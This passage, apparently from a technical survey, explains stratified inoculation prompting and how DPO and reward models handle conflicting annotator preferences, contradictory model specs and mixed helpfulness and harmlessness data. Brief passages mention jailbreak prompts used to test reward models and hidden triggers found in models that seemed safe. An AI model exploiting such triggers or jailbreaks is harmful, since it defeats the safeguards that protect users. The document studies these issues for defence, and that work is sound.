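Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt on every example, and so leaves the model to guess how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, propose to demonstrate that case directly. They consider datasets in which most responses show a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, such as French text in capitals, and a few show only the wanted one. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, treats the two groups differently:

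- Examples that show both behaviours keep the inoculation prompt.
- Clean examples appear with many other prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated sentences and explicit requests not to show the unwanted behaviour.
- The clean examples appear more often than their number would suggest. In the main experiments they made up 5% of the data but 25% of what the model saw in training.

This works on the same principle as adding true claims to the questions about inventors. The wanted behaviour appears alone in many varied prompts, which makes it harder for the model to tie the unwanted behaviour to some incidental feature.

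Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared the method with ordinary inoculation in six set-ups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, including kinds of prompt not used in training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the clean examples just as often but with the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain.

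The method depends on correctly identifying clean examples. When the researchers put responses with the unwanted behaviour among the clean ones, the model showed that behaviour more often under ordinary prompts. Giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples did little harm, so a developer should leave doubtful examples out of the clean group. The errors in these tests were random, but an automatic classifier might consistently miss the subtle cases.

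Users can also still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. Replacing some of the training responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the behaviour under that prompt roughly in proportion. Replacing half left about half of the behaviour, as frequency matching would predict. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also made the behaviour depend mostly on a password, which a developer could strip from users' requests.

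Other researchers have replaced the written label with something users can't type by accident. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unsafe data with a specially learned token, which let harmless styles spread to ordinary prompts while holding back misalignment. The token performed worse than inoculation prompting, and the paper describes it as a complement at best. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses a removable set of weights to produce the unwanted behaviour during training. The basic version strongly suppressed that behaviour but preserved less of the wanted behaviour than a prompt did.

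Stratified inoculation has so far been tested only in controlled settings, with one wanted behaviour, one unwanted behaviour and a known set of clean responses. In real datasets, a single response may show several unwanted behaviours to varying degrees. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also used a fixed list of prompts and didn't search for ones that might defeat the method, so they can't rule out triggers like those Dubiński and colleagues found in models that had seemed safe.

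## What preference training does when preferences disagree

When demonstrations contradict each other, SFT teaches a model to give each response in proportion to its share of the data. Preference training has a different effect, which is easiest to see with one contested pair. Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and a share $p$ of them prefer A. Let $u = \beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$ be the scaled margin in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the model towards A and away from B. The average loss per label is

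$$L(u) = -p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(u) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(u) = p$, which gives

$$u^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the annotators split 50/50, their labels cancel out, so $u^*$ is zero and the model keeps the reference model's preference. At 70/30, $u^*$ is 0.85. If everyone prefers A, there is no optimum, and the margin keeps growing until training stops.

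A scaled margin of 0.85 doesn't mean that the model answers A 70% of the time. The log-odds of A over B change by $u/\beta$, so at the optimum, training multiplies the odds by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that assigns both responses equal probability, a 70/30 split makes A 7/3 times as likely as B, the same ratio SFT would learn. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, A becomes $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800, times as likely, and B almost disappears. Even a 55/45 split would make the model produce A rather than B 88% of the time. At low $\beta$, DPO turns a modest majority into near certainty, although a short training run may stop well before that point. The formula fixes only the ratio between A and B, so both can lose probability to other text through the squeezing effect.

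### Ranking several responses

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on how each one does against the others. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $r_i$ be the score that training fits to response $i$. In DPO, this score is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If every pair gets the same number of labels, training minimises

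$$-\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

The right side is the number of rivals times $B_i$, the average share of comparisons that response $i$ wins. Adding $\sigma(r_i - r_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides turns the left side into $F(r_i)$, where $F(r) = \sum_j \sigma(r - r_j)$ is the same increasing function for every response. A response with a higher $B_i$ therefore has a higher $r_i$.

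$B_i$ is a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals they beat across all the ballots. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that reward models trained on mixed annotators rank responses this way. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero trace the underlying mathematics to a 2009 result by Anderson and colleagues. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof needs a finite optimum, which may not exist when annotators are unanimous, so they add a small penalty on large scores to cover that case.

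Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. These are the shares of comparisons that each response wins:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers B to C and the annotators who dislike A rank it last. Solving the equations numerically gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's, so at $\beta = 0.1$ training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. If the dataset had contained only A and B, training would have multiplied the odds of A over B by about 58.

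Choosing B may be reasonable, since no annotator ranks it last. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank A first, C second and B last, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win.

DPO also starts from the reference model's probabilities, so its final ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. In the example, A would still be more likely than B after training if it were more than 21 times as likely as B under the reference model.

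Holliday and colleagues show that when these probabilities are combined with the fitted scores, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability. They used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four responses to each of 1,399 prompts. For one prompt, adding a single such annotator lowered the response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. This can happen because a surprising win changes a fitted score more than an expected one does. If the new annotator's second choice usually loses, its score can rise by more than the first choice's.

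At $\beta = 0.1$, such reversals occurred for about 14 to 20% of the prompts on which one annotator could noticeably change the outcome, and those prompts were a minority of the total. The reversals were negligible when the reference model assigned all four responses equal probability. When Holliday and colleagues trained real models with DPO on these rankings, the probabilities closely matched the predicted optimum, so the effect also occurs in practice.

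### The choice of comparisons

The Borda result assumes that each response appears equally often. In practice, the models that write the candidate responses produce some kinds much more often than others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO then ranks responses by a weighted version of the score:

$$B_i = \sum_j d_j P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ii} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

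where $d_j$ is the share of sampled responses that are response $j$. A response compared with itself counts as half a win.

In the example, let A and B appear equally often, and let C appear $x$ times as often as each of them. A's score is then proportional to $0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6x$, and B's to $0.4 + 0.5 + x$. A wins when $1.1 + 0.6x > 0.9 + x$, or $x < 0.5$, which means C appears less than half as often as each of the others. The winner can therefore change even though no annotator has changed their mind and C has no chance of winning. Collecting more labels at the same frequencies wouldn't change the result.

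Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often this matters. They estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons. The ranking of answers could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136. For half of the 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Survey answers differ from chatbot responses, so the 20% may not carry over, but the study shows that the effect can occur with preferences estimated from real survey data.

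They also show that DPO can favour a response that nobody strongly wants. Suppose three equally large groups score short, medium and long summaries as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If the difference in scores determines how likely each annotator is to prefer one summary over another, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral reference model, DPO makes the medium summary about 14% more likely than either of the others. Training on the average scores would make it about 28 times less likely than either. The results differ because a comparison records which summary an annotator prefers but not by how much.

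### What anonymous labels can't reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly needs that information. Preference training follows the majority, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although including it would give a higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's income, the criterion the annotator used, or a passing mistake.

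They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to annotators who choose probabilistically. For instance, a 50/50 split could come from annotators who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing views, and the anonymous labels are the same in both cases.

Distributional preference learning tries to detect these disagreements by fitting a range of scores to each response instead of a single number. In one version, a response $a$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$. If an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

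$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A small gap between narrow distributions and a larger gap between wide ones can explain the same 70/30 split, so the method has to combine evidence from many comparisons. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

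Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explains, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the normal version, the explained share was 0.89 with only the helpfulness data, 0.77 with only the harmlessness data, and 0.53 with both. The method thus detected a second criterion without any label for it.

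They also gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
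| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the score at the bottom 1% of each distribution, which penalises responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Compared with the standard model, this roughly halved the preference for harmful responses and lowered helpfulness by 2 points. The standard model trained on both datasets did slightly better on both measures than the midpoint of the two single-criterion models, so mixing the criteria produced a compromise between them, with no sign of additional damage.

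The fitted ranges are more useful as a warning that annotators disagree than as a measure of how much. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard estimators can't reliably recover, from anonymous labels, how much annotators differ on a pair. Distributional preference learning gets an answer by assuming a particular form for the scores. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that the method also doesn't record which group of annotators holds which view. They consider this harmless when judging single chatbot responses but a problem for a series of decisions, where the same group could lose every time.

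### What annotator information adds

Knowing only that two labels came from the same person helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose annotators split 50/50 on a pair of responses. If they are all indifferent, someone who judged the pair twice would give the same answer about half the time. If they belong to two firm camps, each person would nearly always repeat their answer. Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked labels to predict this consistency, then use its predictions to correct the DPO loss for how much annotators differ. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation with three types of user, it moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average score.

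With a label from every type of user on every pair, an exact method becomes possible. Let $\Delta_k$ be how much more type $k$ values response A than response B, so that this type prefers A with probability $\sigma(\Delta_k)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all prefer A})}{\Pr(\text{all prefer B})} = \prod_k \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)} = e^{\sum_k \Delta_k}$$

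The unanimous labels therefore determine the sum of the differences, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average. DPO converges to the right model if it trains only on unanimous pairs and its margin is multiplied by the number of types.

This method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with more than three types, any loss that trains the model directly and converges to the right answer must also discard those pairs. A developer who wants to use them has to either accept an approximation or train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

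The exact method was tested on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Its agreement with the true average score was 71.7%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the simulated labels for each training pair were redrawn until all three types agreed. This would be expensive with real annotators, and the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels.

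### Disagreements between people

Much of the disagreement in human preference data reflects taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. After setting aside ties and cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They labelled samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences in length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the responses.

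Developers often combine such labels by majority vote before training. For the contested pair, this changes $p$ from 0.7 to 1 and removes the finite optimum, so the model trains as if the annotators all agreed. A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels scored the two responses 1.57 apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 apart when they had strong opposing preferences. Training on every individual label made reward models less confident overall, but they still didn't clearly distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. One reason may be that each pair has only a few labels, so a model has to learn from the text alone which kinds of response divide people. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores were better at detecting contested pairs.

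### Contradictory guidelines

Annotators trying to follow the same written rules can also disagree, because the rules may conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026), drawing on work by Buyl and colleagues, notes that whoever ranks the responses has considerable discretion when rules conflict. The same problem affects *Constitutional AI* and similar methods, which use language models as annotators.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and their answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

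The researchers then had three language models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. In some cases, answering a risky question broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

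The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77% of 5,000 responses, and some of the disagreements were over questions such as whether leaving evolution out of a science curriculum counts as a factual error. Written rules can therefore produce conflicting labels even when the rules don't contradict each other.

Differences between models are only indirect evidence that a specification contradicts itself, because they may come from training or ability. Models can also all resolve a contradiction the same way, which hides it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, therefore examined the text itself. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and had Claude Opus 5 search for situations in which two rules of equal authority can't both hold. Claude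 reported 13 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed five.

In one of these cases, a developer's software requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the model should follow such instructions without comment when a program will read the output, but under another it should point out false premises. Annotators who apply the first rule will prefer a plain translation, and those who apply the second will prefer one with a correction. If annotators split evenly, DPO leaves the model's existing preference unchanged, so the guidelines have no effect on this choice. Neither study measured how often contradictory rules lead to contradictory labels in real training data.

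### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers also create disagreement when they combine datasets that use different criteria. An early comparison, *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), trained Mistral-7B models on the helpfulness labels in BeaverTails, the harmlessness labels, or both. It found that mixing hurt DPO more than SFT. These are the instruction-tuned model's scores on a test of toxic language, where higher is better:

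| Training data | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Harmlessness | 1.98 | 3.52 |
| Helpfulness | 1.15 | 2.17 |
| Both | 0.99 | −0.03 |

With both SFT and DPO, models trained on the mixture scored lower than models trained on either dataset alone, so the smaller share of harmlessness data can't fully explain the drop. The mixture's score was 0.6 below the midpoint of the two single-dataset scores with SFT and 2.9 below it with DPO. But DPO also changed the score much more when training on harmlessness alone, so its larger drop may partly reflect a stronger effect on this test. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the mixture stayed within 2 percentage points of those trained on a single dataset. The researchers suggest that the mixture scored lower because similar prompts came with conflicting responses, but they didn't test this.

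In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness data, or both. Of the test items that at least one single-criterion model got right, the mixed models also got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Even when the mixed models ranked the responses correctly, they usually scored them closer together than the single-criterion models did.

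The 57% figure overstates the harm from mixing. The mixed models mostly learned to judge as models trained on helpfulness alone did, and their average accuracy on the helpfulness tasks was only about one point lower. Much of what they failed to retain came from trick questions on which the harmlessness models did unexpectedly well. On one set of these questions, harmlessness models chose correctly 74% of the time, helpfulness models 23% and mixed models 21%.

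Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments on the models' internals are stronger evidence of interference. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness model into a mixed model shifted its judgements one way, and copying it from a harmlessness model shifted them the other way. The models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger models may have more capacity to represent the two criteria separately.

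The balance between datasets can matter as much as their content. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) reports that ordinary preference training on a mixture of UltraFeedback, for helpfulness, and SafeRLHF, for harmlessness, considerably lowered scores on a helpfulness test. Giving the two tasks equal weight avoided most of the loss without changing the preferences themselves. But equal weights didn't help with a mixture of general helpfulness and coding data. Models trained on either dataset alone averaged about 39% on four tests, while models trained on both averaged 35% with or without equal weights, slightly below the starting model's 36%. A mixture can therefore lower performance even when its datasets, like these two, don't obviously disagree about what makes a response good.

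Training on one criterion after the other also has varying effects. Holliday and colleagues prove that, in theory, two rounds of DPO on the same set of responses lead to the same optimum in either order if each round uses the previous model as its reference. Real models, however, also carry what they learn over to other prompts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tested both orders on four datasets and found that the result depended on how the two criteria were related. Training on helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF partly degraded performance, while training on instruction-following and honesty in UltraFeedback improved both.

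## Preference methods designed for conflicting data

When annotators disagree, DPO ranks responses by their average share of wins, a version of the Borda count, and the model doesn't learn which annotators preferred which responses. To address this, some researchers treat a conflicting label as an error and remove or correct it, while others allow that both sides may be right and change the training to use both labels.

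### Removing conflicting pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who found conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback, keep only the pairs on which different criteria agree. In their setting, each pair has a single label, given on one of $\kappa$ aspects such as helpfulness or honesty, and the model should maximise the average score over all aspects. The derivation of DPO then ties the model's probabilities to that average, so the score on aspect $k$ equals $\kappa$ times the average minus the scores on the other aspects. For a pair labelled on aspect $k$, the loss becomes

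$$-\log \sigma\big(\kappa\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}) + \text{PD}\big), \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{j \neq k}\big[r_j(q,y^+) - r_j(q,y^-)\big]$$

The preference divergence (PD) is negative when the other aspects also favour the preferred response and positive when they favour the rejected one. At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{PD})$. Suppose there are four aspects, and the two responses differ by 1 on each of the other three. Then $\sigma(-\text{PD})$ is 0.95 if all three agree with the label and 0.05 if all three disagree, so a conflicting pair initially has about a twentieth of the influence of a consistent one.

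The dataset doesn't contain the scores this loss needs, so Zhang and colleagues train a 3-billion-parameter reward model to estimate them and correct for its bias towards long responses. They keep the 30% of pairs with the lowest PD and run ordinary DPO on those.

To test the effect of conflict, they built three versions of UltraFeedback that differ only in how many labels contradict the overall preference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each and compared its answers with those of a model trained on overall labels. A score of 1 is a tie, and higher is better:

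| Conflicting labels | All data | Random 30% | Selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.21 |

On AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate of the model trained on all the data fell from 21.1% to 16.4% as conflict in the data rose from 10% to 30%. The win rate of the model trained on selected data fell less, from 26.1% to 24.7%.

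All three versions have the same amount of data, so the comparison is unusually good evidence that conflict itself does damage. But the tests measure overall quality, and by that standard a label that contradicts the overall preference is wrong.

Removing conflict also explains only a small part of the gain from selection. Relabelling every pair by its average rating across aspects gave a win rate of 22.2%, about 1 point higher than with 10% conflicting labels. Selection added 5 points. In the selected pairs, every aspect favours the same response, often clearly, so these pairs may also be easier to learn from. Another selection method, which uses one reward model and ignores the separate aspects, reached 23.3%.

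DPO on the pairs with the highest PD left models worse than before training. In a test on sales scripts for Taobao's live shopping service, a model trained on the most conflicted 30% scored 0.48 against its starting point, compared with 1.43 for the least conflicted 30%. Most aspects contradict the labels on those high-PD pairs, so DPO trained the model in the wrong direction. Reversing the labels might have been an alternative to discarding the pairs.

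### Correcting the demonstrations

Both the SFT data and the comparisons can contain errors. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies training in which both are unreliable. A small model wrote the demonstrations for a larger one, and a classifier built on the same small model judged the comparisons. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

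After SFT, the larger model did better than its small supervisor but worse than when it was trained on correct demonstrations. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing. On the mathematics task, DPO helped when a perfect judge made the comparisons, even though it started from the same flawed model.

The cause seems to be a trade-off in the choice of $\beta$. A small $\beta$ worked best with a perfect judge because it let the model move far from the flawed SFT model. With the unreliable judge, only a large $\beta$ gave any improvement, but a large $\beta$ also keeps the model close to the SFT model. A small $\beta$ greatly amplifies even a modest majority, so a judge that prefers a particular wrong answer 60% of the time could make the model give that answer almost every time.

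Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to edit the demonstrations. Each round of iterative label refinement has three steps:

1. The SFT model writes an alternative to each demonstration.
2. The judge compares the two, and the alternative replaces the demonstration if it wins.
3. The researchers train a new SFT model on the updated data.

Even a poor judge can improve the data this way. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations and 70% of the alternatives are correct, and when only one of the two is correct, the judge picks it 70% of the time. If these errors are independent, about 74% of the demonstrations are correct after one round. Each mistaken comparison affects only one demonstration, and no reference model keeps the new SFT model close to the old one.

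Refinement improved the model more than DPO in all four simulated settings and in a study where people wrote demonstrations and compared responses under time pressure. When supervision is reliable, DPO works well and refinement is unnecessary. The calculation above also assumes that errors are independent, but a judge that shares the model's misconceptions would approve the same mistakes. If the disagreement is about taste, refinement rewrites the data to match the judge's preferences.

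### Moving hard pairs to another loss

Some preference pairs are hard to learn from because the two responses are almost equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started by confirming that DPO learns less from these pairs. When they trained Llama-3-8B on sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, results got worse as the gap between the two responses' ratings narrowed.

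Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest. It runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5, then runs SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. These responses can still be worth imitating even if they only narrowly beat another good one. SFT doesn't lower the probability of the rejected response, so it avoids the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found when the preferred and rejected responses are similar.

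MixDPO's advantage over DPO depends on the test. For Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4% with MixDPO and 9.4% with DPO. Running SFT on the hard pairs also gave a higher rate than discarding them. But on Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO 20.4%.

The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, about half the pairs go to SFT, and the rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. Most of the benefit of preference data therefore still comes from the contrast between responses.

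Two responses can have similar overall ratings but differ sharply on individual criteria. If one scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and the other scores 3 and 9, their averages are equal. MixDPO would treat them like a pair of nearly identical answers and train the model to imitate whichever one the dataset marks as preferred. Pang and colleagues don't separate these cases, so their results apply to near-ties in general, not specifically to opposed preferences.

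### Separating strategy from execution

A preference label can also combine two judgements that a developer would rather keep separate. One solution may take a poor approach but carry it out perfectly, while another takes a better approach but makes an arithmetic error. If the first solution wins the comparison, the model may learn to prefer the poor approach.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, divide DPO training into two phases. They prompted a model to solve 450 mathematics problems using each of eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. A judge model scored every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first phase compares the best-scoring strategy for each problem with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs. The second phase uses 2,680 pairs in which both solutions follow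 the same strategy, mostly an original attempt and a corrected version.

After the first phase, models chose the best strategy for a problem 68 to 78% of the time, up from 35 to 46%. On DeepMath, one of the sources of the training problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 64.2% of held-out problems before training, 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after the second. Each test set has 150 problems, so the total gain is about eight problems. Most of the gain came from better execution, even though the first phase greatly improved the choice of strategy.

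The first phase doesn't completely isolate the effect of strategy. The researchers sampled only one solution per strategy, so a good strategy is labeled bad if that solution happens to contain a mistake. Averaging several attempts per strategy would give a more reliable label.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that comparing every pair of strategies would create conflicting signals, because the second-best strategy would lose to the best but beat the third. These comparisons are consistent, since a single ranking satisfies all of them. Leaving some out may still help by concentrating training on the best strategy.

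On HumanEval, a programming test, the same DeepSeek model scored 79.2% with the full method and 76.1% with ordinary DPO. The two methods differ in their scoring, pairs and training schedule, so this comparison can't show how much the separation into phases contributes.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

If both sides of a conflict are legitimate, a developer can tell the model which one to follow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, built a dataset of dilemmas in which people may reasonably want opposite things, such as taking a risk or avoiding it. Each dilemma $x$ has one answer $y^+$ for a stated preference $s^+$ and another answer $y^-$ for the opposite preference $s^-$. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, trains on both in the same update:

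$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_+ \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, s^+) - \lambda_- \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, s^-)$$

This method is a form of SFT with a cue in the prompt, since $y^-$ is not a rejected response. The stated preference removes the direct conflict, and the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ mainly affect how quickly the model learns each side.

The table shows the average accuracy over both sides when models chose an answer to suit a stated preference:

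| Model | Before training | SFT on one side | SFT on the other | SFT on both | Paired fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 79.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0 | 64.5 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 86.6 | 88.9 |

Training on only one side taught the Qwen models to ignore the cue stating which preference to follow. After SFT on the first side, the 3B model's accuracy on that side rose from 48% to 85%, but its accuracy on the other side fell from 64% to 35%, even though the test prompts included the cue. When every training example favors the same side, the model can reduce the loss without using the cue.

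The benefit of pairing over ordinary SFT on both sides' answers is less certain. With equal weights, the two losses have the same minimum for the same demonstrations, so any difference must come from how training proceeds. Putting both answers in one update might prevent a run of examples from one side pulling the model away from the other. That could explain the 15-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B, but the gap for Llama was only 2 points. On a second dataset of behavioural questions, Llama scored 96.7% with either method.

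Users rarely state their preferences this plainly, so Wang and colleagues have the model infer a preference from three of a user's past choices and add it to the prompt. The method can then be used for ordinary users, but the answer depends on whether the model inferred the preference correctly.

### Finding a step that helps both objectives

A developer may instead want one model that balances several objectives without being told which one matters for each prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each objective its own DPO loss. The simplest way to combine the losses is to add their gradients with weights that the developer chooses:

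$$g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$$

With equal weights and the gradients used earlier, $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the weighted sum $g_0$ is $(0.5, 1)$. Its inner product is 2.5 with the first gradient and 0 with the second. A small step against $g_0$ therefore lowers the first loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the second unchanged.

Conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 method for networks that learn several tasks, looks for a better step near $g_0$. It chooses the one that gives the largest improvement on whichever objective improves least. The result is

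$$G = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert \frac{G_p}{\lVert G_p \rVert}, \qquad G_p = p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_2$$

where $c$ limits the size of the correction and $p$, between 0 and 1, minimises $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\lVert g_0\rVert \lVert G_p\rVert$. With $c = 0.5$, the minimum is at $p = 0$, so $G_p$ is simply $g_2$. The length of $g_0$ is 1.118 and that of $g_2$ is 2.236, which makes the correction $0.25 \times (-2, 1) = (-0.5, 0.25)$. The new step direction is

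$$G = (0.5, 1) + (-0.5, 0.25) = (0, 1.25)$$

Its inner product with each gradient is 1.25, so the step lowers both losses at the same rate. The first loss falls half as fast as it would with the plain sum.

Chen and colleagues found that the correction can favour the less important objective too strongly, so they cap each coefficient in $G_p$ at the developer's weight for that objective. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap reduces 0.7 to 0.2, which gives the first objective the larger share of the correction. The cap has no effect in the two-vector example, because $G_p$ contains only $g_2$ and the formula rescales its length anyway.

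They tested the method on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One objective was quality, as judged by annotators, and the other was conciseness, with the shorter summary always counted as better. The objectives conflicted in 60% of the pairs, where annotators judged the longer summary to be better. When the objectives had unequal weights, the comparison methods generally improved the more important one and made the other worse, while this method improved both.

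That improvement must come from the 40% of pairs on which the two objectives aren't opposed. The researchers measured each objective by the average of $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the summary it prefers minus that of the other. For an opposed pair, the two objectives have margins $m$ and $-m$, and $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$ whatever the model does, so these pairs can't change the combined total. The method seems to learn more from the agreement in the data and to be hurt less by the conflict.

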